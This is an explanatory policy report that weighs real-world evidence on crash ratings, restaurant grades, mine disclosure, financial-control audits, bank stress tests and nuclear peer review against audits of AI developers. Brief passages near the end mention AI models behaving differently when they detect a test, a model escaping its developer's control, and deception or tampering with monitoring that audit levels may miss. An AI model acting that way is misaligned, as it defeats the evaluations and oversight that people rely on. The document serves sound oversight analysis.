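Back-checks can show that an auditor measured something wrongly, but finding out whether it was worth measuring requires comparing the reports with the harm that followed. Researchers have done this for cars, restaurants, mines and heart surgery, where they could count deaths, injuries or illnesses. The clearest link between good scores and safety comes from American crash tests.

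### Crash ratings and deaths on the road

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US non-profit, has published crash ratings since 1995. In its original side test, which began in 2003, a 3,300-pound barrier about as tall as the front of an SUV hit the driver's side of a vehicle at 31 mph. Dummies the size of a small woman sat in the driver's seat and the seat behind it. Engineers rated each vehicle good, acceptable, marginal or poor based on the dummies' injury readings, how well their heads were protected and the damage to the cabin. According to IIHS's *About our tests*, the institute buys its vehicles from dealers, which makes it hard for a carmaker to supply a specially strengthened one.

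Teoh and Lund's *IIHS Side Crash Test Ratings and Occupant Death Risk in Real-World Crashes* compared the side ratings with deaths between 2000 and 2009. All 72 groups of vehicles in the study had side airbags for the head and torso as standard, so the result couldn't simply reflect which vehicles had them. Death counts came from a federal census of fatal crashes, and crash counts came from a large federal sample of police reports.

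| Rating for driver protection | Driver deaths | Deaths per 100,000 left-side crashes | Deaths per million vehicles registered for a year | Risk of death in a crash compared with poor, after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 150 | 92 | 4.4 | 70% lower |
| Acceptable | 44 | 136 | 6.8 | 64% lower |
| Marginal | 99 | 190 | 12.3 | 49% lower |
| Poor | 64 | 347 | 17.1 | – |

The last column adjusts for the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's type and weight. Deaths per registered vehicle and deaths per crash are both about three quarters lower for vehicles rated good than for those rated poor. Vehicles rated good may also have better technology for avoiding crashes, but that would reduce only deaths per registered vehicle, so most of the benefit seems to come from better protection once a crash happens.

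However, the ratings in this table leave out the rear dummy, which is included in the overall rating that buyers see. On the overall rating, marginal vehicles had slightly fewer driver deaths per 100,000 crashes (126) than acceptable ones (135). Good and poor vehicles were still far apart, at 91 and 277. A buyer could therefore trust the difference between the top and bottom ratings more than the order of the middle two.

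The institute's frontal ratings have a more mixed record. When two similar vehicles collide head-on, the driver of one rated good in the original frontal test is 46% less likely to die than the driver of one rated poor. For a newer test, in which only a quarter of the vehicle's width hits the barrier, the difference is 12%, according to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023). Vehicles rated marginal did 5% better than those rated poor, but *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* reports that this difference was not statistically significant. IIHS points out that federal databases don't identify this kind of crash, so the study had to count every frontal crash, and the benefit in the relevant ones is probably much larger. That is plausible, but the gap in the data also means that nobody has confirmed the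 rating on the crashes it was designed for.

Frontal ratings also leave out weight. Driving a car into a fixed barrier imitates a crash with another car of the same weight, so a small car with a good rating may protect its driver less well than a large one with the same rating. Duong and Scott (2025), in *Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?*, estimate that every extra 1,000 pounds in the other vehicle raises the risk of a death by about 31% of its average level. They still see a good reason to ignore weight. Including it in ratings would give buyers more information but could make the public less safe, because people would buy heavier vehicles, which would endanger everyone else on the road and push other buyers to do the same.

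Teoh and Lund worked for the institute whose ratings they were testing. Harless and Hoffer, two university economists, provide an outside check in *Do laboratory frontal crash test programs predict driver fatality risk?* (2007). They compared different versions of the same line of vehicle, because people who choose different vehicles may also drive differently. Better frontal ratings were associated with fewer deaths in passenger cars but not in trucks. VCU News' *Study Says Crash Tests Predict Driver Fatality Risk in Cars* (2007) reports that trucks with the worst rating had lower average death rates than those with the best. Most of this evidence concerned the federal government's crash ratings, and the IIHS sample was too small to settle the question for trucks. But *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates* (2005), which examined the IIHS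 frontal test, also found that the link between results and deaths varied between groups of vehicles.

### Insurers' money and carmakers' responses

Car insurers fund the institute entirely (IIHS, *Member groups*), so a carmaker that dislikes its rating can't fire the institute. More than 100 insurers contribute, and together they write 94% of US private car liability premiums (IIHS, *Membership*). Insurers pay when their customers are hurt, which gives them a financial reason to want ratings that predict injuries.

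Insurers' interests can still differ from the public's. Langland-Orban, Pracht and Large (2012), in *Counterpoint*, accused IIHS of a financial conflict of interest in its research on red-light cameras. A letter in The Washington Times (2011) had already answered similar criticism, arguing that in most states insurers never see the tickets, and that they gain from fewer crashes and claims. Bias would be harder to hide in the crash tests, which that dispute doesn't concern. If the institute favoured some carmakers, people would die in those companies' highly rated cars more often than the ratings implied, and outsiders could find this in the federal records.

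Carmakers' responses to the tests have caused more trouble than the insurers' funding. Some carmakers strengthened only the side of the car that IIHS tested. In 2016 IIHS took seven small SUVs with good ratings for a crash at the driver's front corner and crashed them at the passenger's front corner. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that only one performed well enough for a good rating. The Toyota RAV4 would have been rated poor, because its passenger side caved in up to 13 inches further than its driver's side. IIHS had encouraged carmakers to fix the driver's side first if that was quicker, and it began rating the passenger side in 2017. Most vehicles now do well on both.

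A successful rating also stops being useful to buyers once every product does well. Only 17% of the vehicles tested in 2003 earned a good side rating from IIHS, but all of those tested in 2010 did. Carmakers had a commercial reason to improve. Duong and Scott estimate that an IIHS safety award raises demand for a model by about 11%, although some of that may come from the advertising that follows. In 2021 IIHS introduced a side test with 82% more energy so that ratings would again separate vehicles. It could do so because it owns the test. An Illinois auditor would have no power to raise the standard if every developer passed easily, and the developers write most of that standard themselves.

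### The disputed success of restaurant grades

The Los Angeles restaurant grades are the usual example of disclosure that works, but part of the evidence for them has not held up.

In November 1997 a television station aired hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens in Los Angeles. Two months later Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to post their inspection grades. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that the grade cards raised inspection scores by about 5%, and that an A brought in about 5% more revenue than a B. Scores could have risen because inspectors became more generous, so Jin and Leslie also checked hospital admissions for food-related illness, which inspectors couldn't influence. These fell by 20% relative to the rest of California.

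*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reproduced this result but found two serious problems with it.

One problem was a salmonella outbreak. Jin and Leslie's hospital data covered only 1995 to 1999. Ho and colleagues collected hospital data back to 1983 and salmonella reports back to 1964, and found that the largest outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California just before Jin and Leslie's data began. Its main source appears to have been contaminated eggs from one large ranch, and Northern California was largely unaffected. Illness in Los Angeles was therefore already falling when the grades were introduced, so comparing the county with the whole state made the grades appear to have caused the decline. Between 1997 and 1999, the salmonella rate fell by 41% in Los Angeles and by 46% in neighbouring Orange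 County, which had no grades.

Ho and colleagues then applied the original method to the rest of Southern California, as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998. None of them changed its grading policy in that period, but the method still produced an effect about as large as the one for Los Angeles.

The other problem was in the statistical model. As a second comparison, Jin and Leslie used digestive disorders that don't come from food, such as ulcers, because restaurant grades shouldn't affect them. The full calculation would be:

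effect of grades = (change in food-related admissions in Los Angeles − the same change elsewhere) − (change in other digestive admissions in Los Angeles − the same change elsewhere)

The original model allowed the two kinds of illness to follow different trends in Los Angeles but assumed a single trend for both everywhere else, where food-related admissions were in fact falling and the others were rising. The table gives the changes using the rest of Southern California as the comparison. They are in logarithms, so −0.19 means a fall of about 17%.

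| Change after 1998 | Los Angeles | Rest of Southern California | Rest of Southern California, as the original model would estimate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food-related admissions | −0.19 | −0.19 | −0.05 |
| Other digestive admissions | +0.08 | +0.09 | −0.05 |

With the real trends, the effect is (−0.19 + 0.19) − (0.08 − 0.09), or about zero. With the single trend of −0.05, it is roughly −0.28, which would mean grades had cut food-related admissions by about a quarter.

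When Ho and colleagues corrected the model to allow separate trends but kept the rest of California as the comparison, the estimates of the effect shrank by between a third and a half. The effect disappeared when they also switched the comparison to Southern California. It lost statistical significance when they instead kept the whole state but added campylobacter, a common food infection that the original study had left out.

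Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply with the same title, argue that admissions fell in Los Angeles relative to central and Northern California. They accept that the fall was not significant relative to the rest of Southern California, and suggest that the grades may have improved hygiene across the region. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, find this unlikely, because the region covers more than 55,000 square miles and its illness rates had been falling since 1994. A benefit that spread from Los Angeles should also have appeared there first, but Jin and Leslie's model shows the full effect everywhere in the first quarter of 1998, before inspectors could have graded most of the county's roughly 20,000 restaurants. Adding two earlier years of data also showed that Los Angeles and Northern California had not been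 following similar trends before the grades.

Handan-Nader and Ho have a much stronger case, but they haven't shown that grades are useless. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and revenue. Hospital admissions for food poisoning are rare and vary a lot from year to year, so a small benefit would be hard to detect. Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018) describes a later study that linked grades to less illness.

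Other researchers question the grades themselves. *Fudging the Nudge* examined over 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions and found flaws in the design and practice of grading. The Transparency Policy Project describes grade inflation in San Diego, large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York and some evidence that inspectors in Los Angeles became more lenient. The studies on both sides of the dispute over hospital admissions can't show whether an A restaurant is safer than a B, because they compared areas and years rather than individual restaurants.

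Nobody re-examined the analysis behind the mistaken finding on illness for 16 years. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world adopted restaurant grades after the original study, and officials or commentators cited the finding in 61% of the policy debates that Ho and colleagues identified.

### Mine-safety records in financial reports

The US government already published mines' safety records when Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010. The act required mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, to repeat those records in their financial reports. The requirement made no new information public, so any change it caused must have come from putting the records in front of different people.

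Christensen, Floyd and colleagues compared mines whose owners had to do this with mines whose owners did not. Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* summarises the results for 151 registered owners. Relative to other mines, safety citations per inspection hour fell by about 11% and injuries by 13%. Productivity also fell, probably as a result of the safety improvements.

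Christensen and colleagues think the most likely reason is that investors became more aware of safety. An early version of the study, *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, found that a company lost an average of 0.39% of its value when it disclosed an order about an imminent danger at a mine. For a company worth $5 billion, that is almost $20 million. This result fits Weil and colleagues' advice to embed information in readers' routines, because investors already read financial reports but few would have searched a mining regulator's database.

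It is less certain that the two groups of mines would otherwise have changed in the same way. Congress acted three months after an explosion killed 29 miners at Upper Big Branch, a West Virginia mine that belonged to a listed company. Other listed companies may have become more careful because of the disaster rather than their new reporting duty. Owners also report the injuries at their own mines and could have hidden some. But citations, which government inspectors issue, fell by a similar amount, so hidden injuries probably don't explain the whole result.

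Mandated emission figures are harder to interpret because researchers usually judge a company by figures it produced itself. A company can lower its figure just by changing how it estimates emissions, so a fall in reported tonnes is good evidence of cleaner air only if someone outside the company also measures the pollution or its effects, as the back-checkers did in Gujarat.

### Surgeons who can choose their patients

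Report cards for heart surgeons and hospitals count deaths, which are hard to misreport. To be fair to surgeons with sicker patients, statisticians compare each surgeon's deaths with the number they would expect from the patients' age, illnesses and other recorded risks. But the surgeon may know more about a patient than the records show, and can sometimes refuse to operate.

Suppose a surgeon treats 90 ordinary patients, of whom 2% die on average, and 10 very sick patients, of whom 20% die. The official formula underestimates the very sick patients' risk at 10%, so the expected number of deaths is 2.8. The surgeon's average will be 3.8, which looks about 36% too high. If the surgeon refuses the ten sickest patients, both numbers fall to 1.8 and the surgeon's record matches the expected one, although the surgeon is no more skilful and ten people have to find someone else or go without surgery.

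According to Ho and colleagues, Dranove and co-authors concluded in 2003 that report cards for heart surgery had made society worse off because of how hospitals selected patients.

New York's public report cards for heart surgery may not have caused the improvements that came with them. Deaths from heart surgery in the state fell substantially around the time the cards were introduced, but *Statistical and Clinical Aspects of Hospital Outcomes Profiling* (2007) notes that northern New England achieved a comparable improvement and a similarly low death rate with a confidential programme.

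Similarly, if a regulator published how often each company's AI models caused serious errors, a developer could improve its figure by refusing to serve hospitals or power companies, which might then turn to a less careful developer. A fair comparison would have to account for the difficulty of the work, which the developer would usually know more about than the regulator.

### What AI developers lack

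Crash ratings and mine records share four features: researchers can count the harm, every company faces the same test, there are many cases to compare, and the company doesn't choose the tester. The Los Angeles grades had these features too, which let Ho and colleagues discover that an influential claim about the grades was probably wrong. These features don't guarantee that a report works, but without them it is very hard to tell whether it does.

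| | Crash ratings | Restaurant grades | Mine-safety records | Audits of AI developers in Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm that researchers can count | Deaths in each type of vehicle | Hospital admissions in each area | Injuries and citations at each mine | Few known incidents and no complete record |
| Common test | Same barrier and speed | Same county checklist | Same federal safety rules | Mostly each developer's own framework |
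| Number of cases | 72 groups of vehicles in about 267,000 crashes | Over 20,000 restaurants | Mines of 151 registered owners, compared with others | About five leading developers |
| Who chooses the tester | An institute that insurers fund | County | Federal government | Developer |

The small number of developers is the hardest of these to change. Even in poor-rated vehicles, only about 3.5 drivers died per 1,000 left-side crashes, compared with 0.9 in good-rated ones. With only 1,000 crashes in each group, chance could easily have hidden the difference.

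There is far less data than that on AI developers. If two of the five leading developers received bad reports and had a 4% chance of a serious incident each year, while the other three received good reports and had a 1% chance, the reports would be highly informative. Yet there would be about a one in three chance that none of the five had a serious incident in ten years. With no incidents to compare, researchers could not tell these reports from useless ones.

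IIHS has many cases partly because it rates vehicles rather than carmakers. Researchers could similarly compare AI models rather than developers, or count minor failures across millions of tasks. That would give them enough cases, but they would still need to show that minor failures predict serious ones. IIHS could check its crash-test dummies' readings against real deaths, but nobody can yet do the equivalent for a catastrophe that has never happened.

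A common test would be easier to arrange. California's legislators found in SB 53 that developers' voluntary reporting was not always "consistent and sufficient", and they called for standardised, objective reports. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a collection of safety rules and cases, reproduces the passage. But the law still lets each developer write its own framework. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) argues that disclosure rules should aim at real safety outcomes, because a developer can publish a long list of measurements that have little to do with safety. The crash tests support that argument, but IIHS needed years of federal death records to establish which of its ratings mattered most. AI models also pose a problem that cars don't, because a model can behave differently when it detects a test.

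A law could change who chooses the tester, but for now most outside reviewers of AI developers work by agreement with the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on how evaluators could work inside developers, suggests that evaluators might keep editorial control of their reports while the developer corrects errors and asks for redactions. It also describes an optional clause that would let the developer block publication, although the public would still learn the purpose and dates of the review. Carmakers can't block publication by IIHS, which can buy any car on sale, crash it and publish the result. Outsiders can similarly pay to use a released AI model, but they can't buy access to one that the developer keeps for internal use.

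## Audits of internal controls, bank stress tests and nuclear peer reviews

Accounting fraud, bank failures and nuclear accidents are closer comparisons for AI than car crashes, because they are rare and most of the evidence that could predict them is confidential. Auditors, bank supervisors and nuclear engineers look for warning signs beforehand, and their warnings have usually been more informative than their clean results.

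### Auditing a company's financial controls

After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Under Section 404, the managers of a listed company must assess its internal controls over financial reporting every year. At larger companies, the outside auditor must also give an opinion on those controls.

The auditor has to report any "material weakness", a gap in the controls that leaves a reasonable possibility that the company won't prevent a material error in its accounts or catch it in time. For example, if one employee can add a supplier to the payment system, approve its invoices and pay them, that could be a material weakness even if the employee is honest and no money has gone missing. The Illinois auditor will also be reporting dangers rather than losses when assessing an AI developer's internal controls.

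Donelson, Ege and McInnis (2015), in *Internal Control Weaknesses and Financial Reporting Fraud*, tested whether weaknesses in a company's internal controls predict fraud. They collected 14,093 yearly audit opinions on controls from late 2004 to 2007, of which 1,488 reported at least one weakness. They then looked for frauds revealed within three years of an opinion that led to a settled shareholder lawsuit or federal enforcement action. They excluded frauds revealed within a week of the opinion, since an auditor who already knows about a fraud will report weak controls. On average, the frauds came to light about 17 months after the opinion.

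The study paired companies that had a weakness with similar companies that had none. Fraud later emerged in 2.49% of the cases with a weakness and 0.92% of the others, so the warning was associated with about 2.7 times the risk.

Company-wide weaknesses, such as poorly trained accounting staff or doubts about the integrity of senior managers, predicted fraud, but weaknesses confined to one process or account did not. In 27 cases a fraud was already under way when the auditor reported a weakness, but the weakness was in the same area as the fraud in only five of them. Donelson and colleagues conclude that company-wide weaknesses give senior managers the opportunity to cheat anywhere in the accounts. Over 90% of the fraud cases named the chief executive or the chief financial officer. Many accountants had argued that controls could do little about fraud at that level, because top executives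 can override them.

A weakness report could also have prompted lawyers and regulators to investigate, so they would have found more fraud at those companies even if no more had occurred there than elsewhere. The result held when the researchers dropped cases in which the legal complaint mentioned the weakness, though lawyers don't always mention what prompted them to investigate. Companies with weaknesses also had more suspicious patterns in their financial statements, which don't depend on anyone investigating. These findings make extra scrutiny an unlikely explanation for the result.

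If AI developers are similar, an auditor's finding that safety staff have no power to delay a release could be more informative than a finding that they skipped one test. But a developer could cause a catastrophe even if nobody overrides a control or deceives anyone.

### Most of the frauds followed a clean opinion

Auditors had reported a weakness in internal controls before only 36 of the 127 frauds, according to the American Accounting Association's *Much criticized though it has been, this financial rule provides early warning* (2017).

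The table shows how much each kind of opinion changed the chance of fraud. It applies the 2.49% rate to all 1,488 adverse opinions, although the researchers could match only 1,406 of them. The total is 225 rather than 127 because the same fraud can follow more than one yearly opinion.

| Auditor's opinion on controls | Number | Followed by revealed fraud within three years | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
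| At least one material weakness | 1,488 | About 37 | 2.5% |
| No material weakness | 12,605 | About 188 | 1.5% |
| All | 14,093 | 225 | 1.6% |

The overall chance of fraud was 1.6%, and a clean opinion lowered it only to 1.5%. Nearly nine in ten opinions were clean, including most of those given to companies where fraud later emerged. A warning raised the chance by more than half, to 2.5%, which is a reason to look more closely at a company but not to assume it is dishonest.

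Judging these audits by fraud may be unfair, because the auditor's task is to find weak controls. *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (Rice and Weber, 2011) tested how well auditors and companies did that, using companies that had later corrected their published accounts and whose errors could be traced to weak controls. Only 32.4% had reported a weakness while the errors were still uncorrected. The rest had told investors that their controls were effective, and their auditors had agreed. The share that reported weaknesses also fell over time.

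A clean opinion can't be strong evidence of sound controls if about two thirds of companies with weak controls also get one. Suppose that one company in five has a material weakness and that every company without one gets a clean opinion. A clean opinion then has a likelihood ratio of 0.676 and lowers the chance of a weakness from 20% to about 14%.

The true detection rate could be higher or lower than 32.4%. Some companies whose auditors spotted a weakness early will have fixed it before it caused an error, so they never entered the sample. Others may have had weak controls and wrong accounts that nobody discovered.

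The companies that failed to report their weaknesses tended to be larger, to need outside capital and to pay their auditors more for other services. Companies were more likely to report weaknesses when the auditor had put in more effort, or when the auditor or the managers had recently changed. This fits the evidence from factory inspections, where returning auditors reported fewer violations. It also suggests that some weaknesses went unreported because of incentives rather than because they were hard to find.

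Companies also had little to fear from staying silent. *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?* (Rice, Weber and Wu, 2015) later found some evidence that companies that had reported weaknesses were more likely to face regulators' sanctions after restating their accounts than companies that had not. The paper's explanation is that managers who have disclosed a weakness can't plausibly claim later that they didn't know about it. According to the American Accounting Association's summary, the study covered 659 companies that restated their accounts up to 2010. Of these, 134 had reported weaknesses beforehand and 525 had not, but 314 of the 525 admitted when they restated that their controls had been weak.

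The US government may soon require fewer of these audits. In May 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed to require them only for companies whose publicly traded shares are worth at least $2 billion, as Ho reports in *SEC Proposes Expanding Sarbanes-Oxley Auditor Attestation Exemptions, Other Reforms to Boost IPOs*. The SEC estimates that this would exempt about 60% of the companies that now need one, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *ICFR’s Role in the Public Company Accountability Framework*.

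### Inspecting the auditors

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors of listed companies. The board annually inspects firms with more than 100 such clients and inspects smaller firms at least every three years. Inspectors review a sample of each firm's audits, and the law requires the board to publish a report on every firm.

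The most closely watched figure is the share of audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency, meaning the auditor signed an opinion without enough evidence to support it. The table's earlier figures come from Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*, and the later ones come from Jha (2026), *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*. The Big Four are Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC.

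| Year of inspection | Big Four audits with a deficiency | All inspected audits with a deficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% | – |
| 2021 | 16% | – |
| 2022 | 26% | – |
| 2023 | 26% | 46% |
| 2024 | 20% | 38% |
| 2025 | 8% | 23% |

Some groups did much worse. In 2025 the rate was 58% for foreign firms outside the global networks, and inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they selected, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

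These rates probably overstate how often auditors fall short, because inspectors choose most audits because they are riskier, as Ho and Flook (2026) explain in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*. A deficient audit can also reach the right conclusion. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* reports that only one of 312 audits reviewed in 2025 led to a restatement. This is somewhat reassuring, but an auditor who gathers too little evidence is also less likely to find an error that would require a restatement.

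Researchers in Gujarat measured the pollution again, whereas PCAOB inspectors mainly check whether the auditor did enough work. An inspector of AI auditors could also check the auditor's work without knowing how dangerous a model is. For example, if an auditor read only a developer's summary before certifying that the developer had run all its promised tests, the inspector could report that the auditor had too little evidence.

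The sharp improvement in 2025 is hard to interpret. EY's deficiency rate fell from 37% in 2023 to 28% in 2024 and 5% in 2025, which EY attributes to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. George Kramer, a PCAOB lawyer for 12 years, is sceptical in *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). Kramer puts the odds that chance alone caused the Big Four's improvement at 1 in 14,000, and notes that the earlier trend pointed to a rate of 14% to 17% rather than 8%.

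Kramer suspects the inspectors became more lenient. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed that part. The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget and staff. Audit firms can contest draft findings in private, and the four firms' reports, which all had the same date in 2025, were dated up to nine weeks apart in 2026. Kramer admits this is speculation. The calculation rules out luck only if inspectors chose audits in much the same way in both years, and the delays could have an innocent cause. But investors can't tell from the published rate whether the audits got better or the inspections got weaker.

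The PCAOB is still operating. *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the board approved a plan for 2026 to 2030 and a $350 million budget for 2027, which the SEC must still approve. The plan includes an overhaul of inspections. The PCAOB's *All Auditor Updates* (2026) also lists a November proposal for a permanent programme to inspect brokerage audits.

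Brundage and colleagues want governments to create a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI that could withdraw accreditation. Illinois has no such body. The PCAOB's recent history suggests that such a body would need protection from the firms it inspects and from changes of government, or readers would have the same doubts about its results.

### How the scenario decides a bank stress test

In a stress test, bank supervisors estimate whether a bank would survive a recession that hasn't happened. They start with its capital, the cushion that absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose money, and calculate what would be left:

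capital ratio after stress = (capital + earnings − losses) ÷ risk-weighted assets

Suppose a bank has €9 billion of capital and €100 billion of risk-weighted assets, and would earn €1 billion before losses during a recession. If it loses €3 billion, its capital ratio is 7% and it passes a 6% threshold. If a harsher recession causes €6 billion of losses, the ratio is 4% and it fails. The same bank can pass or fail depending on the recession the supervisors assumed, so readers need to know which one they used.

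In early 2009, during the financial crisis, US supervisors tested the 19 largest bank holding companies. Their harsher scenario assumed that unemployment would average 8.9% in 2009 and 10.3% in 2010. Critics called this too mild. Actual unemployment was higher than the scenario in 2009, at 9.3%, but lower in 2010, at 9.6%. The supervisors estimated that the 19 companies could lose about $600 billion over the two years, and told ten of them to raise $75 billion in total. They also published estimated losses for each company by type of loan, so that investors could compare the assumptions with their own.

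Donald Morgan, Stavros Peristiani and Vanessa Savino, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, studied how share prices reacted to the stress test results. Investors had largely worked out beforehand which banks would need capital, but not how much. Shares in banks with larger shortfalls than expected fell when the results came out. The detailed figures therefore gave investors information that a list of passes and failures would not have.

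The US Treasury also helped calm investors by promising capital to any tested bank that couldn't raise it privately. Only one of the ten, the car lender GMAC, needed that help. The promise made it easier for supervisors to publish bad results, because a failing grade was less likely to start a run on the bank.

European supervisors had no such common fund when they published their test of 91 banks in July 2010. Only seven failed, with a combined shortfall of €3.5 billion. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland both passed. Four months later Ireland had to ask the European Union and the International Monetary Fund for a rescue, largely because of its banks. In March 2011 the Irish central bank published the results of a much stricter test, for which outside consultants had examined individual loans. The central bank found that those two banks and two smaller ones needed another €24 billion,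 nearly seven times the 2010 shortfall for all 91 banks.

The 2010 test had several gaps. It left out Anglo Irish Bank, which had made some of Ireland's worst property loans, and did not test whether banks would run short of cash if depositors withdrew their money, as many did in Ireland that autumn. It also counted losses on government bonds only if a bank held them for trading. Adrian Blundell-Wignall and Patrick Slovik, two OECD economists, pointed out that banks held most of their government bonds outside their trading accounts. If a bank had €20 billion of government bonds but held only €2 billion of them for trading, a 20% fall in their value would have counted as a loss of €0.4 billion instead of €4 billion. This omission mattered less for the Irish banks than for banks with a lot of Greek debt.

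For the next European test, in July 2011, supervisors published more than 3,000 figures for each bank. The verdicts were still unreliable. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed three months before it needed a rescue. But investors could now use the figures on each country's bonds to calculate what would happen to a bank if Greece didn't repay in full.

An AI developer's safety test also depends on its scenario, such as whether the person trying to make a weapon is a novice or a trained biologist. Bank supervisors can at least use past recessions to estimate losses on mortgages and company loans, but AI evaluators have no comparable record for a model escaping its developer's control.

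### Confidential ratings for nuclear plants

US power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Every company that runs a US nuclear plant belongs to it. About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other plants. The team watches operators at work, interviews staff and looks for weaknesses. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (the best) to 5.

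INPO shares its ratings and reports with the plant's executives but not with the public. It has also revealed the ratings to the industry's chief executives at a yearly meeting, so a bad rating is embarrassing in front of the people whose opinion a chief executive may value most. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the ratings when it sets premiums, so a bad one can be expensive. The political scientist Joseph Rees described this system in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the industry's belief that another serious accident at any plant could turn the public against all plants.

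Rees also described a case in which peer pressure was not enough. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, did little. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote to the company's directors, blaming its senior management, and the chairman and president soon left. INPO's reviewers had been right about Peach Bottom, but the people who lived near it couldn't read their reports.

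The evidence for INPO's overall effect is weak, although the industry's record improved a great deal. US reactors produced less than 60% of their maximum output in 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s, and unplanned shutdowns became much rarer. But all the plants joined INPO at about the same time, so there is no comparison group, and the regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in a 2012 study that the break-up of electricity monopolies and the sale of plants to specialist operators raised output by about 10%, which explains part of the improvement without INPO.

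The absence of another meltdown in the United States is also only weak evidence that peer review works. About 100 reactors running for 45 years makes 4,500 reactor-years. If the chance of a meltdown were 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year and peer review did nothing to reduce it, the expected number of meltdowns would be 0.45, and the chance of none would be 64%. If peer review had halved the risk, the chance of none would be 80%.

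Researchers could learn more by checking whether plants with bad ratings later had more minor incidents, but INPO keeps the ratings confidential. It argues that confidentiality makes staff more candid with reviewers. That is plausible, but confidentiality also prevents outsiders from finding out whether reviewers overlook serious faults. In 2002, when INPO had been reviewing the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio for two decades, workers there discovered that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining.

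AI developers might find this kind of candour harder. When the power companies founded INPO, most had a local monopoly, so they lost few customers by sharing their methods or admitting a fault to another company. AI developers compete for the same customers and staff, and a reviewer on loan from a rival could learn valuable secrets. The nuclear reviewers also worked alongside a regulator that kept inspectors at every plant and could shut plants down.

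## What outside reviewers of AI developers have found and missed

Nuclear companies have let outside reviewers into their plants for more than four decades. A few AI developers have recently begun to give outsiders confidential access voluntarily. METR and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) have done most of these AI reviews. They have found weaknesses, but developers or victims revealed most of the serious problems of 2026.

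### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues grade AI audits by how much the auditor could have found, using a scale they call AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At the lowest level the auditor mostly takes the company's word, while at the highest the auditor assumes the company may be lying.

| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditor uses | What the auditor can find | What the auditor could miss |
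|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Access to the model much like a customer's, some private documents, interviews with key staff | Dangerous abilities that appear in standard tests; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; $1 million or more | Partial access to the model's internals, samples of logs, records of decisions, interviews across the company | Sloppy safety work; cherry-picked test results; policies that staff ignore | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
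| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

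In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought that auditors could already do AAL-1 work and might manage AAL-2 by mid-2026, but that the two higher levels weren't yet feasible.

The levels are partly meant to show how far an audit guards against what the paper calls an abstraction error, in which the auditor is right about the thing examined but wrong about the company. For example, an auditor may correctly find a developer's public model well controlled while staff use a riskier one internally. An AAL-1 audit does little to prevent this error, because it usually covers one system.

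The Illinois audit doesn't fit neatly on the scale. Its auditors have a right to see unredacted documents, similar to AAL-2, but no express right to test a model or interview staff, which are both part of AAL-1. An Illinois auditor could therefore know a developer's documents thoroughly but understand its models less well than an outside tester does.

Brundage and colleagues, three of whom work for METR, count METR's first review of an Anthropic risk report, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), among the first AAL-1 audits. AAL-1 is the lowest grade, so the classification is hardly flattering to METR.

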